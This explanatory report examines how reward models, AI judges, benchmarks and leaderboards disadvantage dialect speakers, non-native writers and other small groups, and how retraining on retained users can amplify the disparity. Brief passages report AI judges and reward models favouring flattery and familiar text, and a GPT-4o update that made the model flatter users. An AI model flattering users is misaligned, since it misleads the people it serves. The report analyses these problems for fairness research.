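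All 17 reward models identified the better answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME). Accuracy in WME ranged from 70% to 89%. In AAL it was 4 percentage points lower on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly scored a refusal highest in WME, but in AAL it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

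All 17 models scored the WME version of an answer higher than the AAL version of the same answer, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored a WME reply above an AAL reply.

Mire and colleagues got different results with text written by people. They used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language (AAL) that someone had rewritten in White Mainstream English (WME). Of the 17 models, 11 scored the AAL version higher on average, nine of them significantly. The other six scored the WME version higher, all significantly.

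| Test | Models scoring WME higher | Models scoring AAL higher | Range of effects (positive favours WME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 17 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 11 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

One explanation is that most reward models score original text higher than altered text. The altered version was the AAL one in the first test and the WME one in the second. AAL speakers who checked the respelling method gave its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a reward model might give it a low score for much the same reason it would give misspelled WME a low score. A comparison with WME answers containing equally unusual spellings would help separate the effect of dialect from that of unusual spelling.

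The human-written pairs also have weaknesses. They came without prompts, and tweets look nothing like a chatbot's answers. When the researchers compared these texts across pairs instead of within them, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts with more features of AAL, though such texts may also differ in content. So it is unsettled whether reward models generally score AAL below WME. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is stronger, because both answers went through the same translation and a uniform penalty for odd text would cancel out. But the translation could have made good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

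*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that artificial African American Language (AAL), such as machine-translated text, understates bias rather than exaggerating it. The study used real tweets and found that six language models all preferred a continuation in White Mainstream English even when the preceding text was in AAL. These were not reward models, but if a model rarely produces answers in AAL, raters and reward models have few chances to prefer one.

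It is also unclear whether AAL speakers want a chatbot to reply in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot less trustworthy than one that used standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites other research in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses it. A reward model that always favours WME takes that choice away from both groups.

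*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested whether ten reward models scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem differently when the problem was written in African American Language (AAL) rather than White Mainstream English (WME). Eight showed a significant difference, but the effects were small, and their direction depended on the subject. On average, correct answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in WME, while those to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL. In one family of models, further training reversed the preference.

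These gaps could not change a model's behavior by themselves. They are differences in score for the same answer to two versions of a prompt. Training compares different answers to one prompt, so a bonus or penalty that applies to all of those answers cancels out. The gaps would matter if a developer used the scores to choose training examples from many prompts with a single cut-off, because the cut-off would exclude prompts in the lower-scoring dialect more often.

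### AI judges

Developers often use AI judges because human comparisons are slow and expensive. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early study in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. But high agreement does not show that a judge represents everyone. If raters split 80/20 on every question, a judge that always sides with the majority will match the majority label every time, while the average human rater will match it only 80% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar distortion in tests of judges grading descriptions of computer code. Where human raters disagreed, comparing judges with pooled labels often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

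*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. Each pair expressed the same intent, once in African American Language (AAL) and once in White Mainstream English (WME). When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the WME version more favourably on nearly every trait, though the differences were usually small or moderate. The differences generally grew when the models saw both tweets together. The average effect rose by 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but it did not rise consistently in other versions of Llama. This matters for training because AI judges often compare two answers side by side.

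These tweets come from the same collection as most of the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects*. Most reward models in that study scored the AAL versions higher, yet the language models here described the content of AAL tweets as less intelligent and less articulate. The two studies used different models, but they also measured different things. An AI judge told to assess whether an answer is "articulate" could disadvantage AAL speakers even if a general reward score did not.

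*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. The models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people, and matched men's and women's about equally well. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' similarity to White raters and to Black raters was 0.089 for models with only pre-training and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

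Telling instruction-trained judges to answer as a member of the group in question made their ratings less similar to those of Black, Asian and female raters. The largest drop in similarity for a single trait was 0.074, when judges were told to rate offensiveness as a Black rater would. Black raters did find the texts more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction shifted the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction shifted the judges' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have followed a stereotype of who takes offence. The instruction did help models with only pre-training, bringing their ratings closer to those of every group.

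In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested three models on four sets of texts and found no consistent tendency to agree with one demographic group more than others. The probability of agreeing with a given group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

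The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Both studies used the same collections of offensive comments and workplace emails, and Brown and colleagues also found that models agreed more with White raters on both. On a different set of comments, the models agreed more with non-White raters. The lean towards White raters may therefore depend on the texts and rater pools used, and it is small in both studies. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) likewise found modest but consistent differences between groups when models judged what is reasonable in legal questions.

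The evidence on non-native writers is mixed. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that six models gave lower ratings to texts by non-native writers of Japanese, even though nobody told the models who wrote them. Native speakers did the same, and both marked fluency down most. Lower fluency ratings may be correct in a test of fluency, but the models also rated the writers as less competent and less warm.

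Results for English essay scoring are less consistent. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study in which Liu, Qi and Lu tested a model on 880 essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than human examiners towards all four groups, and most lenient towards the German speakers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that scoring errors for non-native writers increased overall when the model correctly guessed that they were non-native, though the pattern varied between sets of essays.

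Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained models to grade middle-school science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of these students' answers, but they saw signs of bias with only about 200. So the number of examples from a group may matter more than the group's share of the training data.

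AI judges can also favour languages with less training data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges and reward models scored the same content in different languages. The judges gave Hindi and Hebrew the highest scores and put Italian, French and Spanish about 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale. The reward models scored English lowest. As with Elle's dialect gaps, these differences would cancel if all the answers to a prompt were in the same language. They could distort any selection between answers in different languages, and these reward models would put English answers at a disadvantage.

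AI judges also tend to favour their own writing, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that later work linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that an answer's style and the judge's post-training data both affect this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found related biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular models.

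A preference for familiar text could lead judges to score AAL lower. In *The Dialect Tax*, nine pre-trained models predicted AAL less well than WME, giving each token about 57% as much probability on average. Applying this result to judges is conjecture, because predicting a text and grading it are different tasks. The high scores for Hindi and Hebrew also suggest that familiarity is not the only factor.

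### Repeating the process

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write new answers for comparison. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the choices involved, such as whether to train the next reward model on all the comparisons so far or only on the latest ones. In the 80/20 example, keeping old comparisons would preserve evidence from when the model still gave B often, but the odds would still multiply if the newest model also became the reference.

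Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a setup similar to the two cases in the table above. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained them with DPO for several rounds, using the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When each round continued from the previous model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. The one exception combined a large data set with a constant learning rate, where the trait stopped growing after the second round.

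The experiment tests how the loop works, but provides little evidence of how often real raters would drive it. The researchers decided in advance that the newest answers would always win, so no rater or judge could reject them. The traits were also unrelated to social groups. The researchers found much less growth when they trained models only to imitate earlier output.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) provides supporting evidence from mathematics, where reinforcement learning made small models settle on one of the answer formats in their training data. The shift was slower and weaker when the researchers restarted each round from the original model, but this version also used a different training method and performed worse in the end.

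A model can also grade its own answers, without human raters. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If we put that reward into the earlier formula with a β of 1 and make the latest model the reference, each round squares the odds. A model that starts by giving A 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. An exact 50/50 split would stay the same, but any initial lean would grow, even if no person shared it. Other forms of self-judging can behave differently, because a model that grades answers against written instructions may give a high score to an answer it would rarely produce.

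*The Alignment Game* (2025) mathematically models what happens in the long run when people repeatedly choose which outputs go into the next round of training. Depending on how much the preferences of the model's owner and the public overlap, the process can collapse into a consensus, settle on a compromise or mostly follow the owner. The analysis assumes that preferences stay fixed. In practice, people who rarely see the answer they would have chosen may get used to the majority's, and later comparisons would then show less disagreement than there was at the start.

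## Benchmarks and averages that decide which model is released

Near the end of a training round, a developer usually has to choose among several finished candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain that candidates tend to have different strengths but similar overall performance, so a clear lead on one prominent score can settle the choice. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics or coding. Before the user trial described earlier, OpenAI uses its benchmark results as a proxy for how useful a model will be.

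A weakness that nobody tests for can pass both stages. For example, none of the release tests for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users measured flattery. A model that serves a small group poorly can pass in the same way. It can also pass when the tests include that group, because the average score can still be good.

### When the average rises and a group loses

Suppose 5% of a test's questions come from one group. The current model answers 70% of that group's questions correctly and 95% of everyone else's, as the voice assistant described earlier did after most non-native speakers stopped using it. Its average is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 95%, or 93.75%. A new version scores 60% for the group and 96% for everyone else, for an average of 94.2%. A developer who chooses by average score will release the new version.

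On a test of 10,000 questions, the new version makes 95 fewer errors for the majority and 50 more for the group. The gap between them grows from 25 points to 36. More generally, a new version wins on average whenever

group's loss < everyone else's gain × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *p* is the group's share of the test. At 5%, a gain of one point for the majority outweighs any loss of less than 19 points for the group. At 1%, it outweighs any loss of less than 99 points.

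Other rules would keep the current model:

| Rule | Current model | New version | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall average | 93.75% | 94.2% | New |
| Highest average of the two group scores | 82.5% | 78% | Current |
| Highest score for the worst-served group | 70% | 60% | Current |
| Highest overall average, if every group scores at least 65% | 93.75% | Fails | Current |

Reporting the scores by group would not determine which model is released, but whoever approves the release would see the ten-point drop. A floor gives the group fairly weak protection, since the rule in the last row would still allow its score to fall from 70% to 66%. Averaging the two group scores protects the group more strongly, but it gives each of the group's questions 19 times the weight of any other question, which becomes hard to defend as groups get smaller.

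If the developer builds each candidate from the last winner and faces the same trade-off twice more, the group's accuracy will fall to 40% while the average rises to 95.1%. That would be disparity amplification, even if the group's share of the training data stayed the same. But the same trade-off may not keep coming up, since many improvements help everyone. Outsiders can't tell how common such trade-offs are because they rarely see group scores for rejected candidates.

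### What the test sets leave out

None of the alternative rules will help a group that the test hardly covers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages, and found that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset. The ten languages with the most resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. A developer could therefore report a good score in one of these 160 languages without having tested whether the model can reason, follow instructions or refuse a dangerous request in it.

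A language with only one test is also exposed to contamination, where a model scores too high because it saw the test questions during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for this by checking whether models did better on the original questions than on paraphrases. On one older test, 67.9% of model-language combinations showed signs of contamination, while several newer tests showed almost none. The method is less reliable in languages the paraphrasing model handles badly, so it could miss contamination there.

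Translation is the usual way to cover more languages cheaply. In the same audit, 56% of dataset-language combinations were translations from English, and 36% were original work in the language. The datasets covering the most languages tended to have the least local content.

The best-studied case is MMLU, a collection of English exam questions in 57 subjects that developers often machine-translate to test other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to review 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. North America or Europe was the subject of 84.9% of the questions about a region, and 86.5% of the culture labels were Western, compared with 1.1% African. A Yoruba translation of MMLU therefore partly tests how well a model can answer questions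 about the United States in Yoruba.

The choice of benchmark questions affects how models rank. *Global MMLU* ranked 14 models on a full sample of questions, then separately on the culture-specific questions and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the culture-specific questions produced an average of 5.7 changes in rank per language, and the rest produced 3.4. Culture probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The culture-specific set is less than half the size of the other, so its rankings are noisier, and more than half of its questions come from the humanities, where models may have different strengths.

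Counting countries can also give a false impression of coverage. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) reviewed all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, and found that 362 (8.4%) were about the Global South. But 128 of those were about Colombia, including 117 that asked when a municipality was founded. The researchers traced these to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share is 5.4%.

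A developer also can't calculate a score for a group without knowing which questions or ratings belong to it. These are easy to identify for languages and much harder for age, ethnicity or dialect. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 papers whose benchmarks relied on human annotators. Seventeen gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. That information would show whose idea of a correct answer the test contains, though it would not by itself identify the groups the test serves badly.

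Better tests exist, but developers seem to rarely use them. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third reported no multilingual test, and only four reported testing safety in languages other than English. Almost none used the tests written from scratch in African or Indian languages. Companies may run tests they don't publish, so these figures may miss some of the tests that influence a release.

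### Leaderboards and their voters

Public leaderboards let people ask their own questions instead of using a fixed set. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for neither. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used to turn raters' choices into a reward model.

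Anyone can vote on Arena, but its voters are not representative of users. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, software developers are overrepresented among the site's visitors. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The French government runs a similar site, and its own account, *compar:IA* (2026), reports that voters there tend to be already interested in AI. Their preferences may not match those of people with weaker digital skills.

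English is heavily overrepresented too, though less than it was. In 600 conversations that Zahra and colleagues sampled from an early Arena collection, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Much of the growth was in Russian, which went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A more multilingual leaderboard may therefore still have very few voters in the languages that were missing.

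Who votes would hardly matter if all groups liked the same models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested whether groups differ in their preferences. They had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talk with pairs of unnamed models and compare them, then ranked 28 models for each of 22 demographic groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

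Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to separate statistically, so a tiny change could move one of them several places. The results for ethnicity suggest that a single ranking may serve different ethnic groups fairly well, at least in these two countries. They don't cover people who use other languages, and Arena's voters seem to differ more by language than by ethnicity.

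*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that Arena's overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes. This may be partly because many of the models are evenly matched. But separate rankings for each language predicted the votes much better. Some improvement was to be expected, because the rankings were tested on the same votes used to make them, and several rankings can always fit the data at least as well as one. Separate rankings for each kind of task had the same advantage but did little better than the overall ranking, so the effect of language is probably real.

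### Whether developers tune to the scores

A skewed benchmark does a group little harm unless developers use it to choose or train models, which makes it part of the loop of evaluation and training. There is good evidence that developers use skewed benchmarks this way.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models on Arena in the month before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten versions there from January to March. A developer could test many candidates privately and publish only the best result. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

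Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. Voters therefore influence which version is released, and their prompts can become training data for the next model.

How much developers gain from this is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. It reports submitting two versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. In its reply, Arena estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical candidates would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Arena argued that any lasting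 gain must come from a better model.

Arena's argument is about luck, but a lasting gain is the greater concern for an underrepresented group. "Better" here means preferred by Arena's voters. If a developer picks the candidate those voters like most, collecting more votes from the same kinds of people will confirm the choice, no matter how the model performs for everyone else.

The researchers also tested the effect of training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site.

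| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objects that an AI judge decided the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but training on Arena's prompts probably still makes a model better at the kinds of things Arena's visitors ask. Nobody measured whether any group got worse answers as a result, and the small drop on MMLU doesn't settle this because MMLU doesn't measure how well a model serves particular groups.

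Through the benchmark-based quality filter described earlier, a gap in the benchmarks could also become a gap in the text a model learns from.

### The case for averages, and the noise in small groups

Averages reflect what happens to most people. In the worked example, the new version makes 45 fewer errors per 10,000 questions, and refusing to release it would leave 95% of the questions with slightly worse answers. Arena's operators make a similar argument. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people.

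Scores for small groups are also unreliable. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, of which the group supplies 50, and the current model gets 35 of those right. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.127

or about 57% to 83%. The new version gets 30 right, and its interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The two overlap so much that the ten-point drop could easily be chance. Because both versions answer the same questions, the developer can make a sharper comparison by looking only at those where one was right and the other wrong. But suppose there are just five of these, and the new version is the one that fails on all five. If the versions were equally good, the five would still all fall on one side, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. To measure the group's accuracy to within three points, the developer would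 need about 900 questions.

Requiring a minimum score, or floor, for each group makes this worse. If the floor is 70%, a model that is really 75% accurate for a group would fail a 50-question test about one time in six. With ten such groups, this acceptable model would fail for at least one of them 83% of the time.

Real evaluations have the same problem. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 people and AI systems by how persuasive they were, but had only 174 ratings from people aged 70 or over. It warns that differences between groups may partly reflect the number of ratings. Petrova and colleagues collected at least 1,848 comparisons per group and used a statistical method that starts from each model's overall score and adjusts it for each group. This makes the results for small groups more stable, but it also pulls them towards the overall score,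 which could hide part of a real difference.

But the average in the example is unreliable too. On 1,000 questions, its margin of error is about 1.5 points, more than three times the 0.45-point rise that decided the release. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question would not establish whether the rise is real either. A developer who dismisses the group's ten-point drop as noise should, by the same standard, admit that the test hasn't shown the new version to be better overall.

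Small gaps between models on a leaderboard can also be noise. When Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena, one scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank at the top, if those votes are carefully chosen. When candidates are this close, a developer gives up little by using group scores to choose between them.

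Small groups have a further problem if test questions come from a system's current users. Suppose half of the group in the example stops using the system, and the developer draws 1,000 new test questions from the remaining users. The group now supplies about 26 questions instead of 50, and the margin of error on its score widens from 13 points to 18. Its weight in the average also falls, so a one-point gain for everyone else now outweighs any loss of less than 38 points for the group.

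## Users who leave a system that serves them badly

People who leave a system stop supplying it with data, so a group that gets poor service can keep shrinking if the developer retrains on current users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modeled this process mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* and worked out when retraining amplifies the disparity between groups.

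### The retention model

The model divides users into groups. The developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are. Each round has four steps:

1. Every user tries the current version and experiences some error.
2. Part of each group stays. This fraction, the retention rate, falls as the group's average error rises.
3. A fixed number of new users from each group arrives.
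4. The developer trains the next version on everyone who is now using the system.

For any one group:

next users = current users × ν(error) + *b*

Here ν converts the group's error into a retention rate, and *b* is the number of new arrivals. The developer trains the model to minimize average loss, so each group influences the next version in proportion to its share of users.

At a fixed point, the number of users in each group stays constant because as many people leave as join. A group with *b* arrivals per round and retention rate ν has *b* / (1 − ν) users at this point. With 1,000 arrivals per round, a group with 90% retention settles at 10,000 users, and a group with 80% retention settles at 5,000. The second group ends up with a third of the users, although both groups attract the same number of newcomers.

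A fixed point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. It is unstable if small disturbances grow, as with a marble on top of a hill. User numbers always fluctuate a little by chance, so a real system would not stay at an unstable fixed point for long.

In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each began with 1,000 users, and new users joined both at the same rate. The model's accuracy was initially high and similar for both groups. Chance fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and training to minimise average loss began to favour the larger group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data, and the model's error for it was high.

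### When equal groups drift apart

The paper's simplest example is a system that gives everyone the same number. Members of group A want −1, members of group B want +1, and a user's error is the squared distance between the number they want and the number they get. The mean of what all users want gives the lowest average error. When the groups are equal in size, the mean is 0 and everyone has an error of 1.

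Retention is e^(−error), so 36.8% of each group stays. With 1,000 arrivals per group, the fixed point is 1,000 / (1 − 0.368), or 1,582 users in each group. For *K* groups with equal sizes and equal errors, a fixed point like this is unstable if

ρ > *K* × (1 − ν) / *s*

The left side, ρ (rho), measures how much the groups' needs conflict. It is large when a small change in the mix of users shifts the model in a way that greatly raises one group's error. On the right, 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave, and *s* is how fast retention falls as error rises.

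In the example, moving the system's number slightly above 0 raises A's error and lowers B's, each at a rate of 2. The second derivative of the average error, which measures how sharply it curves, is also 2. So ρ is (2² + 2²) / 2, or 4. (The paper prints 1/2 for the second derivative, apparently the inverse, but the final value of 4 is correct.) For this retention function, *s* is also 0.368, so the right side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, equality is unstable.

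Near the fixed point, each round multiplies an imbalance between the groups by ν + *s*ρ/*K*, which is 0.368 + 0.368 × 4/2, or 1.10, so a small gap grows by about 10% per round.

Suppose chance leaves one group with 1,424 users, 10% below the fixed point, and the other with 1,740, 10% above it. The mean shifts towards the larger group. The smaller group's error rises to 1.21, so only 30% of its members stay, compared with 44% of the larger group's.

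| Round | Users in smaller group | Users in larger group | Smaller group's share | Smaller group's error | Larger group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,424 | 1,740 | 45.0% | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1,425 | 1,774 | 44.5% | 1.23 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1,416 | 1,802 | 44.0% | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1,375 | 1,896 | 42.0% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,287 | 2,157 | 37.4% | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1,118 | 3,675 | 23.3% | 2.35 | 0.22 |

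An auditor who compared rounds 0 and 2 would see a change of one percentage point and might put it down to chance. By round 20, the smaller group's error is more than ten times the larger group's.

The smaller group never disappears, because 1,000 new members keep arriving, and it levels off at about 1,019 users. But the larger group's error approaches zero, so almost none of its members leave and it keeps growing. As a result, the smaller group's share of users falls towards zero.

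If both groups wanted the same number, ρ would be 0 and any imbalance would fade. It can also fade if users are quicker to leave. With a retention of e^(−2 × error), at the fixed point only 13.5% of users stay, so most users are newcomers. Because newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group, an imbalance shrinks by about a third per round. This effect would be weaker if people joined on the recommendation of existing users, since a shrinking group would then attract fewer newcomers.

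Equality is even less stable if error is measured as plain distance instead of squared distance. The best single number is then the median, which jumps to −1 as soon as group A has a slight majority. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make equality stable in this case.

### Training for the worst-served users

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the actual one. The developer chooses the smallest group share to protect, such as 20%, which determines how far the imagined mix may depart from the real data. Any group of at least that size could make up the whole of the imagined mix, so the worst-case error is at least as high as the error of any such group. Reducing the worst-case error therefore lowers the upper limit on every such group's error. The developer doesn't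 need to know who belongs to which group.

In practice, the developer picks a threshold η (eta) and trains the model to minimise the average of

max(0, error − η)²

Examples with errors below the threshold have no influence, and the others have more influence the further their errors exceed it. If the threshold is 1, an example with an error of 0.5 has no influence, and one with an error of 3 has ten times as much influence as one with an error of 1.2.

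In most runs of the two-group simulation, the minority's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds of average-loss training. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and it stayed at 75% even when the minority made up only 1% of users.

This protection can greatly increase everyone else's error. In the plain-distance example, with 90% of users at −1 and 10% at +1, average-loss training gives a number close to −1, and DRO gives one close to 0. Moving from −1 to 0 cuts the minority's error from 2 to 1, but it raises the majority's from 0 to 1 and the average from 0.2 to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off group. They acknowledge that objections to Rawls also apply to their approach, including that it is extremely risk-averse. A developer who rejects Rawls's principle could still use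 a milder version of DRO that protects only larger groups, which brings the result closer to that of average-loss training.

DRO also has trouble telling a neglected minority from bad data, because high error is its only signal. A recording with the wrong transcript can look much like a recording of an unfamiliar accent. Traditional robust statistics would discard such outliers, but DRO gives them extra weight, so someone could exploit it by supplying misleading examples. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

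Even without bad data, the examples with the highest errors may not correspond to any group that has suffered discrimination, so the paper calls DRO unsuitable for decisions about loans, admissions or criminal justice. DRO's long-run guarantee is also hard to use. No group's share falls below the chosen minimum if the worst-case error stays low enough in every round, but working out how low it must be requires knowing the retention function and the arrival numbers.

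### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They used 366,361 tweets to build ten simple autocomplete systems, which predicted each word from the one before it. Tweets in African American Language (AAL) made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training data, and the rest were in White Mainstream English (WME). For each mix, the researchers trained one system with average-loss training and one with DRO.

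Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard with help from one of the systems. Each worker got either only AAL tweets or only WME tweets. The study used 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect and collected 1,000 responses. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers counted a yes as staying.

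With DRO, the AAL group's estimated retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85, and its median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0. Both measures fell only slightly for the WME group.

The study simulated its long-run user numbers and did not observe people leaving a system over several rounds of retraining. The researchers considered a live experiment too expensive, so they fitted curves to the survey answers and fed the curves into the retention model. Small differences in the answers become large ones in the simulation. In the formula for the fixed point, a retention rate of 0.7 supports 3.3 users for every new arrival per round, and a rate of 0.85 supports 6.7. By this formula, DRO would double the size of the group if those rates held in every round.

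The survey answers are also a weak guide to how AAL speakers would behave. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they normally wrote, so many of the "AAL users" may have been retyping unfamiliar words. The question was also hypothetical, so workers could say yes without having to act on it. The study suggests that the training method affects how useful people find a system when they type AAL, but it provides much less evidence about whether AAL speakers would leave one.

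### Fairness rules that drive users away

Developers who do know which group each user belongs to could require the system to treat groups equally. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) showed that this requirement can make the loop worse if it equalises the wrong thing. The paper used the same retention model, with two groups and a system that makes yes-or-no decisions.

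A hypothetical medical screening tool ranks people perfectly by risk. In group A, 30 of every 100 people need a follow-up appointment, and in group B, 10 do. If the tool flags 30% of A and 10% of B, it makes no errors. But if a fairness rule requires it to flag the same percentage of both groups, and A is even slightly larger, total error is lowest when it flags 30% of everyone. A then has no errors, while B has 20 false alarms per 100 people. If false alarms drive people away, B shrinks, and 30% remains the best common rate.

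Without the fairness rule, the developer could set each group's cut-off separately, and the size of one group would not affect the service the other received. In this example, the rule creates the conflict that the loop depends on.

Zhang and colleagues analysed three common rules: the same cut-off for both groups, the same percentage of positive decisions, and the same false positive rate. They proved that under each rule, given some assumptions about the data, once a group's share starts to change, it keeps moving in the same direction and eventually levels off. In simulations with artificial data, these rules often left one group dominant, even when the other group had more new arrivals.

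A fourth rule, which requires equal error rates, kept the groups' shares in line with their arrivals. It works in the model because errors make users leave, so equal error rates mean equal retention. But if one group is inherently harder to predict, the developer may have to make the system worse for the other group to equalise the errors.

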